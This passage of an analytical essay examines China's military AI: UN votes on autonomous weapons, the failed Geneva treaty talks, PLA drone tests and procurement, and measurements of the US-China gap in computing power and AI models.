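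The American rule is a department policy and not a law, though, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. The 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models. Those terms barred the models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control, so loosening the directive would also loosen that restriction.

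### Votes and summits

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, and the early ones mostly asked for reports and discussion. The Assembly adopted the first by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). For 2023, the table gives the slightly earlier vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, for which the United Nations listed the countries that opposed or abstained.

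The 2024 figures are from the official roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and the 2025 figures are from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The last three rows show declarations, also voluntary, from a series of summits on responsible military AI.

| Text | For, against, abstaining | China | United States |
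|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164, 5, 8 | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Neither against nor abstaining | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Not against | Against |
| The Hague summit, 2023 | about 60 endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
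| Seoul summit, 2024 | about 60 endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | 35 endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China has kept abstaining in UN votes on autonomous weapons, while the United States moved from support to opposition within a year. The United States changed its vote on military AI in general at the same time. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation objected to "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. Klare connected this to President Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI.

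If Klare is right, the race is already making it harder to agree on some weapons limits, which supports the claim that competition leads governments to drop restraints. But the timing suggests that the change of president in Washington mattered more than anything China did. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* also linked the new American votes to the president's re-election, and the shift in votes went well beyond AI.

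China's abstentions are harder to explain, because China says it wants a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW's members to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". One possible reason for abstaining is the choice of forum, since China has a veto in the CCW but only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. The 2024 resolution had opened consultations to every UN member, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that the CCW was the most appropriate place for the subject.

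A country's vote on a single resolution can be a poor guide to its position, as the vote on nuclear command shows. The Assembly demanded that people keep control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed countries voted against: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Yet Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

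China did something similar in 2024. It did not endorse the Seoul declaration, which included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in a meeting with President Biden. A government may accept a principle but refuse to sign a text that contains it because it dislikes another paragraph, the forum or the sponsors.

### How the Geneva talks ended

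The CCW's expert group continued its talks for eight more years after the April 2018 meeting. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons on 5 September 2026. Campaigners were unimpressed, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the group's report heavily watered down. The decision on whether to start negotiating a treaty then fell to the CCW's Review Conference in November.

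Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold reported that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year.

The majority then gave up the proposal piece by piece. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

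The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide what the instrument should contain or whether it would be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to American and Russian opposition, as did CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

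Løvold's account of the final days does not mention China. China may have sided with the majority, or it may have stayed quiet while others did the blocking. Either way, it kept its veto because the next stage also requires consensus.

### Two readings of China's position

Kania thinks China is deliberately ambiguous. Supporting a ban earns its diplomats credit and puts the United States on the defensive, while the narrow definition leaves the PLA free to build nearly anything it wants. Later events fit this reading fairly well. In October 2025 the foreign ministry still supported a binding instrument, but only "when the conditions are mature", which lets China decide when that is. Some PLA writers also expect people to move outside the decision loop altogether, which gives the Chinese military a reason to keep its options open.

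The other reading is that China really wants limits. It has said so for most of a decade, and it abstained on the UN resolutions rather than joining Russia in voting no. The fears that Chinese defence experts expressed in their own journals also support this reading. Few foreigners read those journals, so the experts had little reason to invent the fears.

China's desire for limits may also be self-interested. Most Chinese military writers thought China was behind, and a country that thinks so has good reason to want limits that would slow its rivals. If that was China's motive, its interest in limits should fade as it catches up. Its record at the summits slightly supports this, since it endorsed the 2023 declaration and neither of the later ones. But China was still asking for an eventual treaty in late 2025, when Beijing had grown more confident.

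Each reading could be true of a different part of the government. Diplomats wrote the position papers, and the air force ran the drone contest. The foreign ministry may sincerely want a treaty that the PLA would resist if it came close to being adopted.

China has promised very little in these texts. Neither China nor the United States has promised to give up a weapon like the anti-ship drone. The texts don't show China's motive, because a government that wanted modest limits could have written the same papers as one that wanted only the credit for supporting them. A published rule that bound the PLA, or Chinese support for a definition that covered weapons the PLA already has, would be much better evidence that China wants limits. Because of American and Russian opposition, China has not yet had to accept or reject such a definition in a treaty.

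## What the PLA buys, tests and displays

In April 2020 Kania surveyed the robots, drones and missiles that the PLA and its suppliers had shown or described in public. She concluded that outsiders could not assess with high confidence how mature these weapons were, or whether the PLA had fielded any with much autonomy. She found no direct evidence that it had fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an "AI weapon". By 2011 the PLA's official dictionary had defined the term as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

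Several PLA weapons came close to being autonomous. The PLA had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy, and had reportedly done similar work on aircraft, perhaps to overwhelm Taiwan's air defences. The designer of the GJ-1, an armed air force drone, called it "highly intelligent" and said it could land by itself in unexpected conditions. But airliners have been able to land themselves for decades, and landing doesn't involve choosing whom to attack.

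Advertising makes the evidence harder to interpret. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese firms were selling drones in the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for targeted strikes. Kania thought Esper was probably referring to the company Ziyan. Drone sellers have good reason to exaggerate, and Kania added that Chinese state media may publish some reports to mislead foreign militaries.

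### Counting drones

In June 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) launched 119 small fixed-wing drones by catapult and flew them in formation. China Daily's *China launches record-breaking drone swarm* (2017) put the previous record at 67. CETC later raised the record to 200. Outsiders learned of both flights when CETC chose to announce them. Janes (2020) dates the 200-drone flight to November 2017, but The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm* puts it four months after the June test. Yicai Global's *CETC Breaks Record for Biggest Fixed-Wing Drone Swarm* reported it on 16 May, months after either date.

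A large drone swarm can be quite simple. In a light show, each drone flies to positions that a programmer has chosen in advance, so adding a hundred drones mostly means writing a hundred more flight paths. The China Aerospace Studies Institute described a Chinese show in which drones formed a flower and a ship, and any drone that could not reach its position landed automatically. That landing takes only one simple rule, although the institute found it intriguing as a sign of autonomy.

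Drones need more autonomy to sense one another and keep apart, and still more to divide up a task and reassign it after losses. Choosing and attacking targets is a further step. A company could go from 67 drones to 200 without adding any of these abilities.

The War Zone's *China Is Hard At Work Developing Swarms Of Small Drones* reports that in some of the simulated missions during the June 2017 test, smaller groups broke away from the formation to complete separate objectives. This suggests that the drones could divide up work, unless a programmer had scripted the split. To find out, an observer would have to change something after take-off, for example by moving a target or removing ten drones, and see whether the others adapted.

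By September 2020 a CETC subsidiary was testing a swarm of loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. It launched them from tubes on a light truck and from helicopters. According to Janes, CETC's footage showed the drones sending pictures back to an operator, which is weak evidence that a person was at least watching and perhaps choosing the targets. The Chinese magazine Ordnance Technology predicted that the truck-mounted version would soon enter PLA service.

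The largest number had hardly changed by January 2026. That month, state television showed a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). The trade blog DroneXL (2026) added that several vehicles launched them at the same time.

The ratio of drones to people is more informative than the total number of drones. A soldier who gave each of 200 drones one second of attention would need more than three minutes to attend to them all, so software must have been flying them. But the soldier could still have chosen every target, for instance by drawing a box on a map and sending thirty drones to it, so the ratio is almost no evidence of who decides what the drones attack.

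The PLA also trains against swarms. Earlier that month, state television showed a naval unit firing ships' missiles at waves of attack drones that a mock enemy had sent in just above the sea. Chinese commercial drone makers have also invested heavily in swarms, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank.

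### Reading the PLA's tenders

The PLA publishes requests for proposals online so that companies it doesn't know can see what it wants to buy. An early CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, analysed 343 AI contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. It concluded that AI was still a small fraction of what the PLA bought.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and an OpenAI language model to select the requests from a larger collection, and the model also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the original Chinese.

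The researchers counted nine thousand requests for anything that supports AI or autonomous technology, including virtual-reality equipment and data storage, but found none for major weapons systems. Many requests were for small sums, with deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA was probably trying out prototypes.

The researchers did not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks. When they report an "emphasis" on something, they mean they noticed a lot of it. The requests have disappeared from the internet, and the researchers cite none individually because the material is sensitive, so other scholars can't easily check their reading.

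Many of the requests concern finding things under the sea. The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines by their sound, help torpedoes home in on targets, and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. It also wanted predictions of how salty the water is and how its temperature changes with depth, because these conditions affect how sound travels and therefore where sonar works well. It also requested data on normal ocean noise, which would help software notice unusual sounds.

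Probasco and colleagues connect this to China's worry about American submarines, which are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones. They admit that the same data would help with fishing and weather forecasting, but assume a military purpose because the PLA bought it. That assumption is fair, although a navy also needs to know these conditions to hide its own submarines.

The PLA wanted algorithms to work out satellites' orbits and orientation, and tools to detect and interfere with their signals. Some of these requests have "target" in the title, but the Chinese word, 目标, can also mean an object that someone only wants to observe. The researchers could not always tell whether an "algorithm" involved AI or only ordinary orbital mathematics.

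The requests for command software were more ambitious. The PLA wanted systems that would collect news, social media posts and business data, and use them to predict social unrest and political tension. At least one was meant to help senior commanders plan their response to "major international and domestic events". Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

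Using software to interpret the news could cause problems in a crisis. Governments often signal through public acts, such as moving an aircraft carrier, and expect people on the other side to interpret them. Probasco and colleagues think the United States may have to signal differently if Chinese leaders come to rely on AI to interpret these acts. In their 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *China's AI Arsenal*, they add that militaries may flood social media with false signals to mislead each other's systems. A government might do this to gain time but instead cause its rival's software to predict an imminent attack.

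Much of the rest has little to do with fighting the United States. The PLA asked for cameras that recognise people wearing masks, and for software that uses phone records to find out whether the phones' owners gamble. It wanted portable equipment for use in Tibet that could make deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings). It also asked for a language model to monitor the internet for signs of a new epidemic.

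The study leaves most drone purchases to a later paper. The Foreign Affairs essay, which covers three years of PLA requests, reports that the PLA is developing swarms that can identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks. The PLA also asked for large quantities of small, cheap drones. "Coordinate attacks" could mean that a person picks the target and software times the drones to arrive together.

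### Who gets the contracts

For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. These contracts are tiny next to China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. But the total leaves out secret contracts and is not a measure of all PLA spending on AI.

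The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 per cent.

The study also offers evidence on whether military-civil fusion works. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies, two-thirds of them founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. This fits poorly with Tang's report that civilian firms are often shut out of the defence supply chain.

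Part of the difference probably comes from the documents. The PLA uses public requests partly to reach companies that have not worked for it before, so a study of public notices will find many newcomers. Old suppliers still dominated the top of the list, where 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. CETC, which built the record-breaking swarms, won more contracts than any other state-owned company. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for three years, which keeps out the newest firms. Civilian companies seem to have won small experimental contracts, but there is less sign of them in the large ones.

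### From weapons to a "battle brain"

The requests for command software fit a change that Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London describes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025). Nouwens found that the uses of AI that outsiders can observe are in areas such as drones, but that PLA researchers see command and control as the next development, with AI acting as a "battle brain" that helps direct the fighting. They expect this use to be central to intelligentized war, but Nouwens considers it far off.

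Simulations could help the PLA make up for its lack of combat experience. According to Nouwens, better simulations would train officers who have never fought and produce data for an eventual command brain. This is a sensible way around a shortage of real data, but if the designers of a simulation wrongly assume that the enemy will back down after the first missile strike, both the officers and the software will learn that mistake.

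The PLA's interest in AI also has a political motive. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officers. Nouwens adds that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders may turn to AI to bypass disloyal commanders. In 2020, Kania made a seemingly opposite argument, that Communist Party leaders value central control too much to hand it to machines. Both arguments could be right, because a party that distrusts its generals might welcome software that sends information directly to Beijing but object strongly to software that acts without approval.

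Nouwens lists bias, political risk and a shortage of talent as serious obstacles for the PLA, along with the unreliability and poor data that Chinese experts complain of. If the PLA overcomes them, Nouwens thinks the risk of escalation will probably rise, because it will be harder to understand how the PLA makes decisions. Nouwens also concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far China's forces have adopted AI, and suggests progress in similar civilian software as a rough guide.

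The Pentagon, which has access to secret intelligence, takes a fairly cautious public view. It published its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, on 23 December 2025. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, Pentagon analysts judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for intelligentized war, and thought it was studying the war in Ukraine for ways to use AI and drones.

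The Pentagon was more worried about the underlying technology. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* reported the Pentagon's view that China had been catching up in generative AI, which produces text and images. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported another finding, that smugglers had probably helped companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei get American chips for projects that might matter to the military.

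The people who made these judgements may have seen intercepted messages or secret test results, but readers of the public version can't examine that evidence. The Pentagon also uses the report to explain China's strength to Congress, which sets its budget. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) noted that the report covers events only up to the start of 2025, so its information is older than its date suggests.

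### A drone carrier, an underwater drone and a language model

CETC's Swarm-2, a vehicle that launches drones, appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2024, and state television later showed the launcher with CETC's logo on its side. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, each launcher reportedly carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and a separate command vehicle can manage 96, the load of two launchers. State television compared this to one person flying 100 kites on a single string.

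The more impressive claims all come from state publicity. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes CETC engineers in a 2026 state television video. They said that "even with zero signal" the drones know how to complete the mission together and can operate "entirely on their own without human controls".

If the mission is an attack, those drones are autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition. They might also fail the test for acceptable weapons that China proposed in 2022, because nobody can suspend a drone that has lost its signal. But the engineers may have meant only that the drones would finish a search or fly home. It is therefore only an inference that a Swarm-2 drone would pick a target and attack it after losing contact.

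Uncrewed vessels are harder to assess. At a defence exhibition in September 2018, a subsidiary of the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation displayed JARI, an uncrewed surface warship reportedly designed for both the Chinese navy and foreign buyers. At the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed underwater drones along with aerial drones and ground robots. Because a parade is state publicity, it is good evidence that the PLA wants people to think about its underwater drones, but it cannot show how far they travel, how noisy they are, or whether the navy has many of them.

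Ordinary radio signals hardly penetrate seawater, so an operator can't steer a submerged drone from a distance the way a pilot steers an aircraft. Unless the drone trails a cable or keeps surfacing for instructions, it has to navigate and avoid obstacles by itself. The evidence that these drones navigate autonomously is therefore stronger than it is for the aerial swarm. But a drone can navigate by itself, for example to map the seabed for a month, without making any decision about killing anyone.

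The PLA has issued tenders for autonomous underwater vehicles, and the Foreign Affairs essay reports that it is experimenting with several kinds, with the eventual goal of tracking American submarines around the world. In 2020 Kania thought fully autonomous submarines were a long way off and AI for interpreting sonar was more feasible. The heavy demand for sonar software in the tenders fits that view.

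The evidence for the decision-support system comes from PLA procurement documents. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, reports that such documents repeatedly name DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download. Probasco and colleagues found requests to deploy DeepSeek's models in a set of documents that ends in December 2024, a few weeks before the company became famous abroad. At least some PLA buyers were therefore following Chinese AI closely.

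One request described a system for predicting events that would use "large foundation models" (general-purpose AI models) together with video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. The two findings together do not show that DeepSeek advises Chinese commanders, because the PLA could be using DeepSeek to translate manuals, and another company's model, or none so far, to forecast crises.

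The PLA wrote these requests to get software and had little reason to impress foreigners with them, so in that respect they are better evidence than publicity. They are weaker in another respect, because they may describe software that does not exist yet. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese military researchers had also used American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

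### The American programmes

In their Foreign Affairs essay, the CSET researchers compared what the PLA is asking for with American programmes and found several close matches.

| Purpose | What the PLA has requested | American programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap drones in large numbers | Large quantities of small drones | Replicator, a plan to acquire thousands of expendable drones |
| Connecting the armed services | Software linking sensors, commanders and weapons | Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control |
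| Finding targets | Software to recognise targets in pictures and sensor data | Maven Smart System |
| Planning operations | Software to help commanders plan and respond to events | Thunderforge |

The American programmes have had trouble too. DroneXL reported that the Pentagon was struggling to make different drones and software work together as it tried to field AI-enabled swarms by 2027. By March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to take a "wartime approach to blockers" that delay military AI. Yet the government had also declared Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, a supply chain risk, which the Foreign Affairs essay says effectively barred it from government work. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more each year on military equipment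 than the United States.

The CSET researchers think these similarities could lock the two countries into a "rapid cycle of iterative technological changes". But similar programmes are by themselves weak evidence that each side speeds up the other. Two armies with the same cameras, chips and language models would probably think of the same uses for them independently. The PLA's requests for ways to find American submarines and interfere with satellites are stronger evidence, because they respond to particular American strengths.

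Publicity can also drive the cycle, regardless of what the weapons can do. State television showed the 200-drone test on 20 January 2026. Three days later, DroneXL called it a milestone that should worry anyone following Replicator, because the United States had not publicly matched its scale. Coverage of Replicator could put similar pressure on China.

### Performance and delegation

Nobody outside the PLA can tell from this evidence how well the systems work. The tenders do not show whether anyone delivered a working product, and the television footage shows tests that went well. The Foreign Affairs essay points out that drones that work in a test may fail in a real battle, where an army also has to train operators quickly and avoid destroying its own drones. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) tried to judge the PLA's readiness another way, by interviewing American,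 Australian, Indian, Japanese, Philippine and Taiwanese officials, including sailors, pilots and soldiers who had encountered Chinese forces. Witnesses who can say whether a Chinese crew handled its ship well still cannot see whether software recommended the manoeuvre.

It is even harder to learn how much the PLA delegates to machines. An article in The Diplomat that CSET publicised as *Machines in the Alleyways* describes PLA-linked research on lethal swarms that would strike with minimal human oversight in urban combat, especially in Taiwan. The CSET researchers also worry that the PLA will lean on AI because its officers are inexperienced. But in 2020 Kania found no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other militaries to remove people from decisions. She expected it to keep them in or on the loop in the near term, partly because the technology was not good enough to do without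 them, a reason that better technology would weaken.

Even a spy who learned today's rules might not learn what would happen in a war. The same drone could wait for approval in an exercise and attack without it once an enemy jammed its radio, if its software allowed both. Chinese commanders themselves may not know how far they would trust such a drone, since many of their AI projects are prototypes built in a few months.

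## Measuring the race

Outsiders can't measure the PLA's AI directly, so they mostly measure the civilian computing power, chips, money and models it can draw on. The United States leads on nearly all of these, but by very different margins. In late 2026 China's best AI model was perhaps three to nine months behind the best American models, while one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

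### Computing power

Companies need huge numbers of specialised chips to train a leading AI model, and more to run it for millions of users. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates how many of these chips the Chinese company Huawei has at its site in Inner Mongolia.

Cottier and Bye worked mostly from satellite photographs. Chips give off heat, so they measured the cooling units on each building and calculated how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for modern AI chips, about 286 megawatts in all, and three of them were already running. They judged from estimates of Huawei's sales that those three held about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, an American chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in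 Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

The estimate for Horinger could be well off. Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, which would put the site at 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Even the top of that range is far behind Colossus 2, and they expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

The gap between the two countries is probably smaller than the gap between their largest sites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all China's data centres at over 24 gigawatts and that of all US data centres at 56, which would give China about 43 per cent of the American total. This comparison overstates China's position in AI, since many data centres hold ordinary servers and Huawei's chips do less computing with the same power. The paper also reports that published estimates of China's capacity differ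 by a factor of 15.

Neither comparison includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that this capacity is equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert chips to H100 units by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Peak speed does not reflect how well the software works, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. The conversion may therefore overstate how useful a Huawei chip is in practice.

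### Chips, electricity and money

China is mainly short of chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. Huawei also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

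China does have plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge power plant construction programme could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power makes it easier to run large numbers of inefficient chips, but only if Huawei can make that many.

Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese internet companies would invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026. The biggest American technology companies are spending several times as much. These totals don't show how much computing power the money buys, and a Chinese company that has to use smuggled chips may pay more and get less computing power.

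The $70 billion is also about 130 times the published value of the PLA's AI contracts for 2023 and 2024 combined. Even allowing for secret contracts, most of the money in the race is clearly commercial, which supports the sceptics' view that companies would hurry anyway.

### How many months behind

Researchers estimate how far a Chinese model lags by giving it a set of tests and finding when an American model first matched its score. Usually no American model has exactly the same score. Suppose a new Chinese model scores 150, and the best American models scored 148 ten months ago and 152 six months ago. The lag is ten months if the researcher uses the lower American score and six months if they use the higher one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through the scores, which here would give a lag of about eight months.

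Researchers also choose different tests and models. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The US government used its own set of tests for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match earlier scores by closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the same gap for hacking in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

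| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
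| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |

The last three rows compare open models with closed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. The best open models are Chinese, but Raschka also put Ergo, an open model from the US company Amazon, 177 days behind.

A single index can yield two estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that open models were 8 points behind in 2026 and that the best models had been gaining 14 points a year. At that pace, the lag is about seven months, rather than the four months of the other estimate. The estimates may differ because new models arrive in jumps and because progress may have been faster than usual in 2026.

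Percentages are even less reliable. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Two months later, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), cited a ranking in which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47.

Part of the reason is that Artificial Analysis, the company behind that ranking, had made its tests harder in late October by adding real software projects, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. The Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world fell to twelfth. 祁 thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can do long and difficult work. Harder tests can also reveal differences between models that both pass nearly every easy test.

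The lag may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that it could reach nine months. The blogger Parekh (2026), in *AI*, links this to an American effort in November 2026 to cut off the smuggled chips, rented chips, and distillation that Chinese companies relied on. Distillation means training a model on a better model's answers.

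If Chinese companies depend that heavily on American technology, the American lead partly drives China's progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore proposes asking how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. A Chinese company that learns mainly from American models would slow down too, while one with its own chips and methods could catch up. The two countries can therefore speed each other up even if neither government is afraid, because one country's companies learn from the other's.

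### From a strong model to a weapon

None of these measurements shows how well either country can fight. If a Chinese company matched the best American model tomorrow, the PLA would still have to overcome its shortage of data and its weak testing before it could use the model in an anti-ship drone. It would also need a version small enough to run on the drone's own chip, factories to build the drones in large numbers, and crews who knew when to trust them. A country could be eight months behind in models and ahead in all of this, particularly if it already makes most of the world's small drones, as China does.

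Hacking needs fewer of these steps, because the model can do much of the attack itself. In July 2026, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The Chinese model scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

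Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. AISI found that it did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had released in June. The lag in this field is a few months, so the United States has sole access to a new ability for only that long. Moonshot AI also published the model, so both the PLA and the Pentagon can download it.

### Export controls

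The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Tang (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the aim is to "maintain an edge" in the rivalry over AI.

Trump loosened the policy in December 2025, when he agreed to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued that this could squander the American lead. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would equal about 37 Horingers.

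Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had still been able to rent them in countries such as Malaysia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a further rule to stop companies from getting around the controls through "remote computing arrangements" in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify who is using their chips.

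The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The government issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

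China has responded by relying more on its own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output suggest that the executive's claim was much too optimistic.

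### Do the controls make war less likely?

The case for controls starts from the idea that a close race is especially dangerous. A company can spend six months testing a new system without losing its lead if it is two years ahead, but not if it is three months ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. tilmanr and Schaeffer similarly hope that American companies could slow down together even without a deal with China, as long as China could not catch up in the meantime.

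This argument depends on the leader using some of its lead to be more cautious. American politicians and companies have more often tried to protect the lead by going faster. Controls could still help by slowing the PLA directly, but many of the applications it has requested, such as interpreting sonar or recognising ships, need far less computing power than a leading language model, so the controls probably hold back China's largest civilian models more than its weapons.

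The case against controls is that they feed the security dilemma. American officials see them as a defensive measure that keeps dangerous technology from a rival, but Chinese officials see them as an attempt to keep their country behind for good, and put more money into Huawei. One of the works that Hatz reviewed compares proposals to lock in a lead with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If China eventually makes all its own chips, Washington will also lose its ability to restrict them and much of its knowledge of how many China has.

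It is hard to know how much the US export controls contributed to China's effort to build its own chip industry. The State Council already wanted to fix the country's weakness in high-end chips in 2017, five years before the controls. They made the problem more urgent, but China would probably have tried anyway.

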